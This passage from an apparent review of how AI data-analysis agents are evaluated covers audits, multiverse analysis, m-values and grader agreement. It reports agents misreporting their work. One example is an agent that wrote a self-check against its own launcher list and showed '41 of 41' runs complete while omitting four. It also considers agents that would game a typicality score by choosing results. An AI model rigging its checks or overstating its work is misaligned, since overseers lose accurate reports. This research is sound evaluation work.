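The standard was strict, since a paper failed if it broke a single item in the integrity rubric, but 104 papers would still have failed with a pass mark of 90% of the items. The newest models did much better than the others. GPT-6 Astra passed the strict check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents passed on none. The agents were working on open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. A tidy dataset with one hypothesis gives an agent fewer chances to claim work it hasn't done, so the failure rate shouldn't be applied directly to AI analysts,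 though the kinds of fault probably carry over.

Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs themselves. In 58 of them, the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched them. It then wrote a completeness check that used the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The check showed 41 of 41 experiment runs as complete, and the agent kept trusting it.

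### Where model auditors fail

An auditor that accepted the "41 of 41" message would have repeated the agent's mistake. The risk is greater when the auditor and the analyst are the same model, because they may overlook the same things. Sonnet 4.5 was both an analyst and the auditor in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, and under the neutral prompt it rejected only 5% of its own runs, compared with 19% to 29% of the other models' runs. It may have been the best analyst of the four. It rejected 48% of its own runs under the strong confirmation-seeking persona, so it wasn't lenient with its own p-hacking. GPT-6 Astra was also both judge and contestant in *Into the Unknown*, and it came first. Lee and colleagues tested how consistently a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, repeated its verdicts, but this doesn't show whether it would have ranked the agents differently.

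Miao and colleagues reduced the risk by using a reviewer from another company. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a system where one AI writes both the checks and the audit, and recommends repeating a sample of the audits with a different model or a human reviewer. Neither remedy helps with a mistake that all the models make, and human reviewers may make it too.

Some faults are better left to an ordinary program. Bertran and colleagues found that the agent confused the direction of the effect in less than 1% of their runs, for example by declaring a hypothesis supported when the estimate pointed the other way. The auditor didn't catch these errors reliably, but a simple rule that compared the sign of the estimate with the hypothesis corrected them all. Programs can also rerun the code and check that each number in the report appears in the output, which leaves the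 auditor free to judge the method.

**The wording of the prompt sets the threshold.** Bertran and colleagues told the auditor to act as a harsh referee and give 13 scores and a verdict, while Miao and colleagues asked one question about serious errors. The pass rates, 67% and 86% respectively, therefore can't show whose agents did better work. Bertran and colleagues also don't state which of the four verdicts counted as a pass. An evaluator should fix the threshold before the audit and report how the results change under a stricter and a more lenient one.

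The auditor also depends on a record that the analyst helped to make. In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records, although the instructions asked for items such as a dated plan, training logs and a list of attempted work. When a log is missing, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent skipped the work or failed to save the evidence. Failing such cases punishes poor filing as if it were fraud, but agents would benefit from concealment if the auditor passed them. The judge in that benchmark could mark an item as undetermined. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which uses the same papers, the judge also had to give a written reason and point to the evidence for every mark, which makes the audit much easier for a person to check. It is safer still for the software that runs the agent to save the record automatically, where the agent cannot tamper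 with it.

A complete record is useful only if someone acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs on long tasks and found that in 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. Audits can also leave known problems unfixed. The finance project described above had separate agents audit each step and required fixes, yet after the last round 108 serious findings, 14 of which could change an estimate, remained open across 69 papers.

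Evaluators can measure an auditor's reliability by giving it analyses whose faults they already know. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) sets up such tests without relying on a model for the right answers. It uses scientists' numerical tests to identify faulty code, reruns code to check reported results, and plants errors in datasets. An evaluator could duplicate some rows in the football data or reverse the skin-tone scale for one league.

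Such a test also needs plenty of sound runs, because false alarms matter more when faults are rare. Suppose an auditor is right 81.5% of the time on both faulty and sound runs, and one run in five is faulty. Of 1,000 runs, it would reject 163 of the 200 faulty ones and 148 of the 800 sound ones, so nearly half of its rejections would be wrong. If it tended to mistake unusual methods for faulty ones, the runs it accepted would also be more alike than the full set of sound runs.

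## Placing a conclusion within the range of defensible analyses

An analysis can pass an audit and still give an unusual result. To see how unusual it is, a grader needs a reference distribution, the set of results that many defensible specifications give on the same data. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which specifications to include, because scoring a report against the distribution takes only simple arithmetic.

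### Building the reference distribution

Researchers first built these sets by hand. Steegen and colleagues introduced multiverse analysis in 2016, and at about the same time Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, described a similar method in three steps: list the reasonable specifications, plot their results, and test all of them jointly. A specification has to meet three conditions to get on the list:

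- It is theoretically justified, meaning that it addresses the hypothesis. A model of yellow cards would fail if the hypothesis is about red cards.
- It is statistically valid. A model of the football data that treats all 146,028 rows as independent would fail.
- It is not redundant. Entering players' height in inches as well as in centimetres adds nothing.

The plot, called a specification curve, shows the estimates from lowest to highest, with a grid underneath that marks the options behind each one. A reader can see, for example, whether all the highest estimates leave out the player's position. The joint test checks whether the curve as a whole could have come from data with no effect. For the football data, a researcher could shuffle the skin-tone ratings among players many times, rerun every specification each time, and compare the median estimate from the real data with the medians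 from the shuffled data. FORRT's *Specification Curve Analysis*, an entry in an open-science glossary, lists this use of inferential statistics as one of the differences between specification curves and multiverse analysis.

Listing specifications by hand is slow. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, spent nine pages of their supplement on the set of reasonable specifications for a single study of whether hurricanes with female names do more harm. Generating every combination of options doesn't avoid this work, because *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) defines a multiverse as containing only the admissible combinations. A list made by one team also reflects that team's idea of what is reasonable.

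Miao and colleagues use AI agents to produce the set of analyses, in a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap. A language model writes three personas for the question, one on each side and one neutral. The opposed personas are included because agents with different beliefs try different options, some of which a neutral agent might never try. In the immigration data, 20 agents with each persona fitted 100 models apiece, about 6,000 in all, and 4,392 remained after every specification was reviewed for major errors. The 60 runs cost about $100.

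Gao and Xiao used a different method because their 150 agents had mostly rediscovered the same decision points. In their framework, one agent reproduces a published paper's main estimate, and another lists every analysis choice with its options. A third rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid by the three conditions above, and picks the significance test. It does both before any agent has computed an alternative estimate, so it can't reject an option for giving an unwelcome result. Other agents then run the remaining combinations of options and check the code.

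For ten papers from a management journal, the agents listed 1,857 options, of which the validating agents rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. Combining all the usable options would have produced far too many specifications, so each grid varies only the four to eight choices that seem most consequential and holds the others fixed. This gave 1,755 specifications in total. The median cost was $56 per paper. The code checks found five errors serious enough to make the results untrustworthy and about 40 lesser ones. In one case, an agent had presented an invalid shuffling procedure as a randomisation test, and the resulting numbers would have looked plausible.

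The same report can score differently depending on whether the reference distribution comes from sampling agents or from listing analyses in a grid. Suppose that 95 of 100 agents fit a logistic regression to the football data and five fit a Poisson regression. Poisson results then make up 5% of the sampled distribution, but half of a grid that crosses both models with every other analytic choice. The 5% reflects the agents' habits and the half reflects how someone drew up the list, and neither measures which model is better.

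### The m-value

The m-value, which Miao and colleagues introduced, is the probability that a defensible analysis drawn from a stated reference distribution gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one. Let D be the data, t₀ the reported result, and A an analysis drawn from the reference distribution Π. T(D, A) is the result of running A on D, such as an estimate or a Z-statistic. Then

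m(t₀; Π) = 2 × min{ P[T(D, A) ≤ t₀], P[T(D, A) ≥ t₀] }

In practice, the evaluator replaces each probability with a share of the specifications. Suppose 5 of 200 specifications give a result at least as high as the reported one. The upper share is 5/200 = 0.025, so m = 2 × 0.025 = 0.05. Doubling allows for extreme results in either direction, as in a two-sided p-value. A result in the middle of the distribution has an m-value close to 1.

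A p-value reflects how a result would vary if the same analysis were run on other samples of data, while an m-value reflects how it would vary if the same data were analyzed in other ways. A report with p = 0.001 and m = 0.02 has a strong result that depends on an unusual analysis. If p were still 0.001 but m were 0.6, most analysts would have found something similar.

An m-value measures only how ordinary a report is for the data, so it is not evidence for or against an effect. In the immigration data, 71% of the agents' specifications gave a negative estimate, so a report of exactly zero would have an m-value of about 2 × 0.29 = 0.58, which makes it an ordinary report on these data.

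Miao and colleagues prove that if a report is a random draw from the reference distribution, its m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One in twenty analysts who choose a specification without looking at its result will therefore get an m-value below 0.05. A single low value is weak evidence of selection, while a surplus of low values across many reports is much stronger evidence.

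The estimated m-value has a standard error of about 2√(q(1 − q)/K), where q is the share in the smaller tail and K is the number of independent specifications. In the example with 200 specifications, the standard error is 0.022, so the true m-value could plausibly be from 0.01 to 0.09. For the 4,392 immigration specifications it would be 0.005, but models from the same agent run resemble each other. If they were so alike that each of the 60 runs counted as one specification, it would be 0.04. Miao and colleagues account for this resemblance by resampling whole runs when they calculate uncertainty.

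### Where the human immigration reports fall

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 specifications that 42 human teams had reported on the immigration question. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws. The excess was smaller below 0.01, where the figures were 1.8% and 1%. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' results had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

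The comparison of significant results adds little to the comparison of all results. The middle 95% of the agents' results runs from Z = −5.3 to Z = 2.9, so every result outside that range is significant. Dropping the insignificant results therefore raises the share outside the range in both groups. The published percentages imply that about 34% of the human results and 30% of the agents' were significant. Because these rates are similar, the gap between 40% for humans and 16.7% for agents mostly reflects the same surplus of extreme human results as the first comparison.

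Selective reporting could explain that surplus, or the human teams may have worked differently from the agents. About 20% of the teams' specifications used a type of model that no agent had produced. The teams also reported an average of about 21 specifications each, which means many of these results were not a team's single hand-picked finding.

The width of the agents' range is a more serious problem for using m-values to detect steering. Reports with Z = −5 and Z = 2.5 reach opposite conclusions, both significant, and both have m-values above 0.05. An analyst who wants a particular answer can choose a supportive specification just inside the range and pass the m-value check. The m-value is therefore least able to detect selection on questions that leave analysts the most freedom, where selection is easiest.

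Part of that width comes from mixing estimands. The reference distribution pools results for six measures of support for welfare and for both the stock and the flow of immigrants. A positive result from flows may therefore look unusual only because most of the other analyses measured something else. Comparing each report only with analyses that have the same estimand would probably narrow the range, which would make selection easier to detect.

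Weak specifications in the reference set can also make an extreme reported result look less unusual. One human analysis had a Z-statistic of −12.2 but an m-value of 0.03, which means that about 65 of the agents' specifications had results at least as negative. All of those specifications had passed review. Immigration levels vary only across about 107 combinations of country and survey year, so results that strong probably come from standard errors that are too small.

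When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the reference distribution with Codex and GPT-5.4, the human reports kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93), and 93% of them had m-values on the same side of 0.05 as before. This is good agreement for a ranking, but it is less reassuring for a team whose report has been flagged. The other 7% is about 63 reports, and only about 121 had an m-value below 0.05 originally. If Codex flagged as many, roughly a quarter of the reports flagged under one system would not have been flagged under the other.

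### Survival rates for ten published papers

Gao and Xiao score a published conclusion by how much of the grid supports it, rather than by the position of one estimate. They define three rates:

- The sign-consistency rate is the share of valid specifications whose estimate has the published sign.
- The survival rate is the share that has the published sign and also p < 0.05, under the significance test that the validating agent chose in advance.
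- The invalidation rate belongs to a single fork. It is the gap between the highest and lowest survival rates among that fork's options.

In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the specifications that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used another definition. The difference, 56 percentage points, is the invalidation rate of that fork, and anyone who relies on the conclusion has to accept the published definition.

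The agents reproduced the main estimates of all ten papers, so none of the low rates below comes from a failed reproduction. Papers D and F have two rates because the agents assessed two results in each.

| Paper | Sign-consistency | Survival | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | The effect is about half the published size |
| B | 72% | 9% | A second research design in the paper supports the result better |
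| C | 95% | 3% | The estimates hold but are much less certain |
| D | 99% / 40% | 78% / 7% | Only the first outcome holds up well |
| E | 22% | 0% | The published sign is in the minority |
| F | 100% / 68% | 67% / 20% | The main result holds, the secondary one is weaker |
| G | 95% | 17% | The p-values sit close to 0.05 |
| H | 77% | 0% | Significance depends on which test is used |
| I | 64% | 10% | The effect shrinks to between a quarter and a third |
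| J | 93% | 47% | Nearly all surviving specifications fail a placebo test |

Survival is much lower than sign-consistency in most rows, and a reader who looked only at survival would misjudge several papers. In Paper C, the median estimate is about 1.2 times the published one, but the standard error grew. The policy applied to whole areas, but Paper C clustered at a finer level. Clustering by area raised the p-value of the paper's own specification from below 0.001 to 0.150.

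A conclusion can fail to survive because of a small loss of precision, even when the estimate stays the same. For example, if the standard error grows by a tenth, a p-value of 0.04 rises to about 0.06. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that a low survival rate can reflect a weak study as well as a fragile choice.

Paper A studied a policy that began on a single date, and all 216 specifications gave a positive effect. The agents tested the specification curve jointly by repeating the analysis as if the policy had started on each of 172 other dates. The real curve stood out (p = 0.035). But a joint test also involves debatable choices. An earlier version with fake dates closer to the real one gave a p-value of 0.09, and another model later rejected this kind of test altogether.

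The significance test was the least stable part of the framework. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the whole procedure, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. Three of the four disagreements came from a different choice of test. For the first outcome in Paper D, the survival rate was 78% with one test and 0% with the other. For Paper H, the rates were 0% and 38%. One agent chooses the test once, so that choice alone can determine the score. An evaluator should report survival under every test that a competent reviewer would accept.

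### More than 300 claims in finance

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* applied a similar procedure to 324 papers that reuse 13 natural experiments. A natural experiment is an event, such as a rule change that covers only some companies, that lets researchers compare affected and unaffected cases almost as they would in a trial. The agents estimated 62,409 specifications and counted each as supporting a claim if it had the published sign and p < 0.10, a looser threshold than in the ten-paper study.

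Across 304 claims about the direction of an effect, an average of 25% of specifications supported each claim, with a median of 15%, and 23% of the claims had no supporting specifications. The estimates had the same sign as the published result 68% of the time.

These figures partly measure how well the agents could rebuild other people's data. The agents found the authors' data or code for only 20 of the 324 papers, and they reproduced the main estimate for 42% of the directional claims. The average share of support was 41% for the claims they reproduced and 14% for the rest. Results for claims whose main estimate the agents could not reproduce are weak evidence about the authors' choices, so the 41% is the better guide to how fragile these claims are.

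Analyses also supported claims less often the more they differed from the authors' own. Among reproduced claims, the authors' specification supported the claim in 81% of cases, rather than 100%, because the agents often used a stricter significance test than the authors. Specifications that differed from the authors' in a single choice supported the claim 64% of the time. The figure was 57% for two differences and 47% for at least three. This pattern would appear if authors had picked specifications that favoured their claims, but also if they had picked good ones and each change made the analysis worse. In either case, an ordinary robustness table is likely to overstate how well a result holds up, because it usually changes one choice at a time.

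For 16% of the directional claims, a single choice was decisive, meaning that at least half of the specifications supported the claim under one option and at most 10% did under another. One paper studied a law that states had adopted at different dates, and the agents used three modern estimators designed for this situation. The claim held in 100% of specifications with the first, 81% with the second and 2% with the third, which averages to 61%. Without the third estimator, the average would have been about 90%, and without the first, about 42%. It is more useful to tell readers that the estimators disagree than to give them the 61%, which depends on how many estimators of each kind were included.

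### When the alternatives are not equally good

Counting specifications makes sense if the choice between them is arbitrary, and often it isn't. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, sort analysis choices into three types:

- In a type E decision, the options are practically equivalent, such as two common cut-offs for outliers that remove about the same number of people. These belong in one multiverse.
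- In a type N decision, there is good reason to expect that the options differ. One may be a less reliable measure, for example, or may answer another question. Researchers should leave out the worse options or analyse them separately.
- In a type U decision, the options may well differ, but nobody knows which is better. Here Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend exploring each option separately.

A few mistakes in this sorting can leave most specifications with at least one inferior choice. If a researcher treats five two-way choices as arbitrary when one option is better in each, only 1 in 32 specifications (3%) uses the better option in all five. With three options per choice, the share falls to 1 in 243 (0.4%).

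Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated data on 300 people in which each standard deviation of inflammation directly raises depression by 0.20 standard deviations. They then built a multiverse mechanically by combining 19 ways of using four blood markers, 16 sets of covariates and four treatments of outliers. The median of the 1,216 estimates was 0.01, and only 27% were significant. A researcher who trusted the median would have concluded that inflammation has no effect.

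Much of the problem came from controlling for fatigue, which half of the covariate sets included. In the simulation, both inflammation and depression cause fatigue. Among equally tired people, those with little inflammation are more likely to have another cause of fatigue, such as depression. Controlling for fatigue therefore creates a negative link between inflammation and depression, which hides the positive effect.

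An m-value based on this multiverse would be misleading. The 99th percentile of the estimates was 0.21, so an analyst who reported that value, almost exactly the true effect, would get an m-value of about 0.02, while an analyst who reported no effect would look typical.

After sorting the choices by type, Del Giudice and Gangestad were left with two multiverses of six specifications each, one for each theory about fatigue. This strict screening leaves so few specifications that the m-value can hardly distinguish one report from another. With six, the smallest m-value above zero is 2 × 1/6 = 0.33. For sets this small, an evaluator would do better to show all six results. Sorting the choices also takes judgement. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) recommends these types to researchers who build multiverses but notes that the classification is not always clear-cut.

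Screening each option doesn't catch a flaw that nearly all the specifications share. Paper J had a survival rate of 47%, one of the best in the ten-paper study. Gao and Xiao's agents then ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect before the treatment could have had one. Of the 91 surviving specifications, 90 showed an effect in that period, so their agreement came at least partly from differences that existed between the groups before treatment. An evaluator who can run such a test, or who has simulated data with a known effect, should give that evidence more weight than any count of specifications.

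### Extra votes and missing ones

A specification that differs only trivially from another still counts separately. *Making Uncertainty Visible* points out that someone could repeat a meaningless change a million times to produce a million nearly identical specifications. Far fewer are enough to change the m-value. In the example with 200 specifications, adding 20 near-copies of the reported analysis puts 25 of 220 results in the upper tail and raises the m-value from 0.05 to 0.23.

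It can also happen by accident. If a list has three ways to calculate standard errors for logistic regression and one for linear regression, logistic regression gets three-quarters of the weight. Gao and Xiao's agents merge identical options with different names, but the survival rate still counts each remaining specification once, however similar it is to the others.

Weighting the specifications can fix this. If specification i has weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the m-value becomes twice the smaller of the two tails' total weights. An evaluator could give each type of model the same total weight and divide it among that model's variants. No set of weights is neutral, since counting every specification once is also a weighting. It is therefore worth calculating the m-value under two or three reasonable schemes. If the m-value changes from 0.03 to 0.30 between schemes, the report's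 position depends more on the choice of weights than on the analysis.

Options that nobody listed are harder to deal with. Many human finance teams averaged relative changes, but the Claude agents never did. A human result from that method could look extreme beside the agents' results even if most experts would have used the method. Leaving out an option can also make a fragile claim look solid. In Paper I, the treated and comparison groups were on different paths before the treatment, and the first set of agents adjusted for this in every specification. GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed the adjustment, and its survival rate was 46% instead of 10%.

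In the cases Gao and Xiao observed, a missing fork always made the conclusion look more robust, but leaving out an option that supports the conclusion would make it look less robust. They recommend combining the forks that several models propose. The models' proposals only partly matched, though, and when two models listed the same option, they gave it the same rating 66% of the time. When a report is rated extreme, the evaluator should first check whether its main choices appear in the reference set. If they don't, the m-value mostly reflects a gap in the set, and a reviewer has to judge the method directly.

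### Training or ranking agents on the score

None of these studies trained or ranked AI analysts on an m-value or a survival rate, so the effects of doing so can only be inferred. The m-value is highest in the middle of the reference distribution, so an agent rewarded for a high m-value would learn to report whatever the typical agent finds. It could do this by running many specifications and picking the one with the middle result, which is again choosing an analysis by its result. The report would look moderate, but the reasons it gave for the analysis would not be the reasons the agent chose it.

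The closest evidence comes from the round in which Gao and Xiao's agents read the top-rated reports and switched measures, apparently copying those reports. Agents competing to be typical would have a stronger reason to copy each other. They would also have a reason to avoid better methods, because a new estimator that corrects a common mistake gives unusual results until others adopt it.

The range could shrink over time if each generation of agents supplied the reference distribution for the next. If training removed the most extreme 5% of analyses in every generation, about 60% of the original analyses would be left after ten generations (0.95¹⁰). The agents' agreement would look like growing certainty, even though nobody had found a fault in the analyses that were removed.

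An agent rewarded for a high survival rate could, if it listed its own alternatives, fill the list with alternatives that wouldn't change its conclusion. A separate person or system should therefore build the reference distribution, although they can bias it too. Bertran and colleagues stress that the distribution of AI analysts' conclusions can itself be steered, and leaving out one of the opposed personas in Agentic Bootstrap would probably shift every m-value. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that AI-made multiverses could also make p-hacking easier by offering researchers many outcomes to choose from.

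It would be safer to reward an agent for knowing where its result falls among defensible analyses. The agent would first state the range it expects from other defensible analyses, and the evaluator would then compare this with a reference distribution built without the agent's involvement. An agent that reports an odds ratio near 3 for red cards would lose no marks for the number itself if it also told the reader that most analyses give about 1.3 and explained why its result differs. The scoring would have to penalise very wide ranges, or an agent could pass by giving a range that covers almost any result. The evaluation would also need new datasets, because an agent may remember the published spread for the football data.

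## Scoring when the experts and graders disagree

Evaluators usually combine several expert judgments into one label by taking the majority view. For the football question, where 20 of 29 teams found a significant effect, that label would be "supported". Splits of 29 to 0 and 15 to 14 would give the same label. In each case, an agent that says "supported" gets full marks and one that says "not supported" gets none, although nine expert teams in the real study would have sided with the second agent. An agent also gets no credit for knowing that the question is contested.

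A soft label records the share of experts who reached each conclusion. For the football question, the label is (0.69, 0.31) because 69% of the teams found a significant effect and 31% did not. To score an agent against this label, the evaluator asks it for a probability instead of a verdict.

### Scoring a stated probability

Let q be the agent's probability that a randomly chosen expert team would find the hypothesis supported, counting a significant effect as support. The Brier score is the squared difference between q and what the team actually found (1 for support, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. If a share p of the experts find support, the expected score is

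p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term depends only on how divided the experts are, and no agent can avoid it. The term (q − p)² is the agent's error, which is zero only if q = p. An agent therefore gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

| The agent says | Expected Brier score on the football question |
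|---|---|
| 1 (certainly supported) | 0.31 |
| 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 (certainly not supported) | 0.69 |

An agent that assigns a probability of 1 to the majority's conclusion scores worse here than one that assigns 0.5. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, gives the first agent an infinite penalty if even one expert disagrees, so the Brier score is more practical for agents that often claim certainty.

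With only 29 teams sampled from the experts who might have taken part, the 95% interval for p runs from about 0.52 to 0.86. A single question therefore cannot show whether an agent that gives 0.6 is better than one that gives 0.75. The evaluator needs many questions, each with its own panel.

This score measures how well an agent predicts experts, not whether it finds the truth. An agent could do well by knowing how social scientists usually work, without opening the data. If most experts make the same mistake, the agent that expects the mistake scores best. An agent that found the real effect in Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulation, and expected other analysts to find it too, would have scored badly if those analysts had used the specifications that missed it.

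The evaluator can avoid confusion by asking the agent for two probabilities, one that the hypothesis is true and one that an expert team would find support for it. The agent can answer 0.9 to the first and 0.69 to the second without contradicting itself. Scoring the first answer requires data for which the truth is known, such as simulated data with a planted effect.

### A ranking that depends on the metric

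Suppose two agents answer the football question and an invented one on which 55% of experts find support. Agent A gives support a probability of 1 on both questions, while Agent B gives it 0.69 on the first and 0.45 on the second.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer on football (69% of experts find support) | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Answer on the second question (55% find support) | 1.00 | 0.45 |
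| Matches with the majority label | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Average expected Brier score against the experts | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Average Brier score if both hypotheses are true | 0.00 | 0.20 |

A wins by the majority label, which counts B's 0.45 as "not supported" and therefore wrong, although B was only ten percentage points away from the experts' split. B clearly wins by the Brier score against the experts. A wins again if both hypotheses later turn out to be true, but that comparison is unfair to B if the evaluator had asked for a prediction of the experts' judgments.

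The choice of metric is therefore an analytic decision in which the evaluator, too, has more than one defensible option. An evaluator who chooses the metric after seeing the scores can choose which AI analyst ranks first.

### Agreement beyond chance

Experts also disagree about whether an analysis is sound. The simplest measure is the share of analyses on which two reviewers agree, but two reviewers who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the analyses. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

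κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer passes an analysis. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two reviewers read 100 analyses, each passes 90, and they disagree on 16. Observed agreement is 0.84 and chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so kappa is only 0.11. If each had passed 50 and they had still disagreed on 16, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.68. When most analyses pass, kappa depends heavily on the few that fail.

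Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different chance term, 2π(1 − π), where π is the average pass rate. With 90% passing, that term is 0.18 and AC1 is 0.80.

Kappa and AC1 can give opposite impressions of the same data. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms. They agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, with a kappa of 0.28 and an AC1 of 0.82. Kappa was 0.12 and AC1 was 0.86 for whether a criticism came with enough evidence. Under a common set of verbal labels, a kappa of 0.12 is "slight" agreement and an AC1 of 0.86 is "almost perfect".

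Miao and colleagues chose AC1 for this reason when they compared reviews of their agents' analyses, most of which passed. AC1 averaged 0.30 between pairs of human reviewers. The AI reviewer agreed with the majority of the three humans on 28 of 40 analyses, for an AC1 of 0.52.

These figures do not show that the AI reviewer agrees with people more often than people agree with each other. A majority of three is more consistent than one person, so almost anyone will agree with the majority more often than with an individual. A fair comparison would score each human against the others in the same way as the AI.

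AC1 has a weakness too, since it can give a high score to a reviewer who passes everything. A reviewer who passed all 40 analyses unread would have matched the human majority on 31 of them, three more than the AI reviewer did, and would have had an AC1 of 0.72 but a kappa of exactly 0. The published figures imply that the AI reviewer failed 11 analyses, only four of which were among the nine the human majority failed. An overlap of two or three would be expected by chance.

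An evaluator should therefore publish the full two-by-two table of passes and fails, whichever agreement coefficient it reports. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse biological images, shows how a single agreement percentage can hide missed failures. On the most critical rubric items, a model judge agreed with an expert 97% of the time. But the expert had failed only 8 of those 221 items, so a judge that passed every item would have agreed 96% of the time. The model judge caught four of the eight failures.

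### How finely reviewers can rank two agents

An AC1 of 0.30 and an average pass rate of 69% imply that two of Miao and colleagues' human reviewers agreed on about 60% of analyses. Two people who each passed 69% at random would agree on 57%. Reviewers passing analyses at random at the same rate would have given 77% of them a majority of passes, and the actual figure was 78%. The verdicts therefore contain little information about which analyses were weak, so agents have to be compared on their averages.

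Those averages need many analyses. If one reviewer judges each analysis and about 69% pass, 40 analyses per agent give a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points on the difference between two agents. Three reviewers per analysis reduce it to about ±12 points. Detecting a five-point difference with one reviewer per analysis would take roughly 660 analyses per agent. The same reviewers should judge both agents, because otherwise one agent may get harsher reviewers.

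Detailed rubrics don't remove the problem, because agents also do better on some tasks than on others. In *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), finance professionals graded spreadsheets that AI agents had built for tasks such as valuing a company. GPT-5.4 averaged 70.9% over ten tasks and Opus 4.6 averaged 61.8%, but GPT-5.4 was ahead by 37 points on one task and behind by 18 on another. The 95% interval for the average gap is about −2 to 20 points, so even a nine-point lead doesn't show which agent is better. There were only ten tasks because grading each one took an expert more than two and a half hours.

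Errors by the grader also shrink real differences. Across all rubric items in the expert comparison, a judge in *BIABench* passed 27% of the items that the expert had failed and failed 7% of those the expert had passed. If one agent satisfies 90% of items and another 80%, such a judge would pass about 86% and 80% of them, so a gap of ten points would look like one of less than seven. An evaluator who knows both error rates can undo this:

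corrected pass rate = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

Kim and colleagues used this type of correction when they had a model count overlapping criticisms. The correction assumes that the grader makes the same errors with every agent, which may not be true. Krumdick and colleagues left Sonnet 4.6 out of part of their comparison because the judge, also Sonnet 4.6, was biased towards its own work. Giving this judge the detailed rubric raised its correlation with the experts' scores from 0.20 to 0.62, but the judge still overrated the AI agents.

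### The human ceiling

A model grader that agrees with experts 75% of the time may be poor or excellent, depending on how often the experts agree with each other. Researchers often call the rate of agreement among experts the human ceiling. One way to find it is to score each expert in turn against the rest.

On the football question, a team's yes-or-no finding matches that of another randomly chosen team 56% of the time. If each team's finding is scored as a certain prediction of the others' findings, the average Brier score is 0.44. An agent that always gives the most common answer, "supported", scores 0.31, a better (lower) score than the average expert's, without doing any analysis. Calling the average expert's score a "ceiling" is therefore misleading, because it measures only how well a typical expert predicts the others.

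Agreement also varies a lot with the type of judgment. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), human examiners' marks had an intraclass correlation of 0.949, where 1 means identical marks. The best model reached 0.888, so it had clear room to improve. Kim and colleagues' scientists agreed only 60% of the time on how significant a criticism was, even with just three levels to choose from. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) also found lower agreement in physics exams on criteria that required interpretation or long procedures than on clearly defined skills.

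Evaluators should calculate a human baseline for each rubric item, since an average over easy and hard items conceals the ones on which experts are split. Agreement can also depend on the quality of the answer. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) found that AI graders of biology answers disagreed with the expert mostly on answers of middling quality, while a second human expert didn't show this weakness. If the same pattern holds for data analysis, a model grader's overall agreement will be highest on tests with many excellent and terrible analyses, and will overstate how well the grader handles debatable ones.

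Some of the disagreement arises when experts write the rubrics. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) had experts write their own rubrics for the same business cases. The rubrics averaged 10.7 items, and two experts' rubrics differed in length by 3.6 items on average. On one case, the human scores ranged from 0% to 100%. A ceiling calculated from experts who share one rubric leaves out this variation, so it overstates how much experts would agree if each decided what a good analysis requires.

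### Whether a model can replace an expert grader

The alternative annotator test turns the comparison with a left-out expert into a decision. Calderon, Reichart and Dror designed the test, described in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), for at least three people who have rated the same 50 to 100 items. For each item, the test leaves out one expert at a time and compares how well the model and that expert match the remaining experts.

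Suppose experts 1 and 2 and the model pass an analysis, but expert 3 fails it. When the test leaves out expert 3, the model matches both remaining experts and expert 3 matches neither, so the model wins. When the test leaves out expert 1, the model and expert 1 each match one of the two remaining experts, so they tie and the test credits both.

Over all items, let ρⱼᶠ be the share on which the model did at least as well as expert j, and ρⱼʰ the share on which expert j did at least as well as the model. The model beats expert j if a statistical test supports

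ρⱼᶠ > ρⱼʰ − ε

after a correction for testing several experts at once. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the model, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts. A model that beats at least half of the experts passes. To compare models, they average ρⱼᶠ over the experts, which gives the probability that the model does as well as or better than a randomly chosen one.

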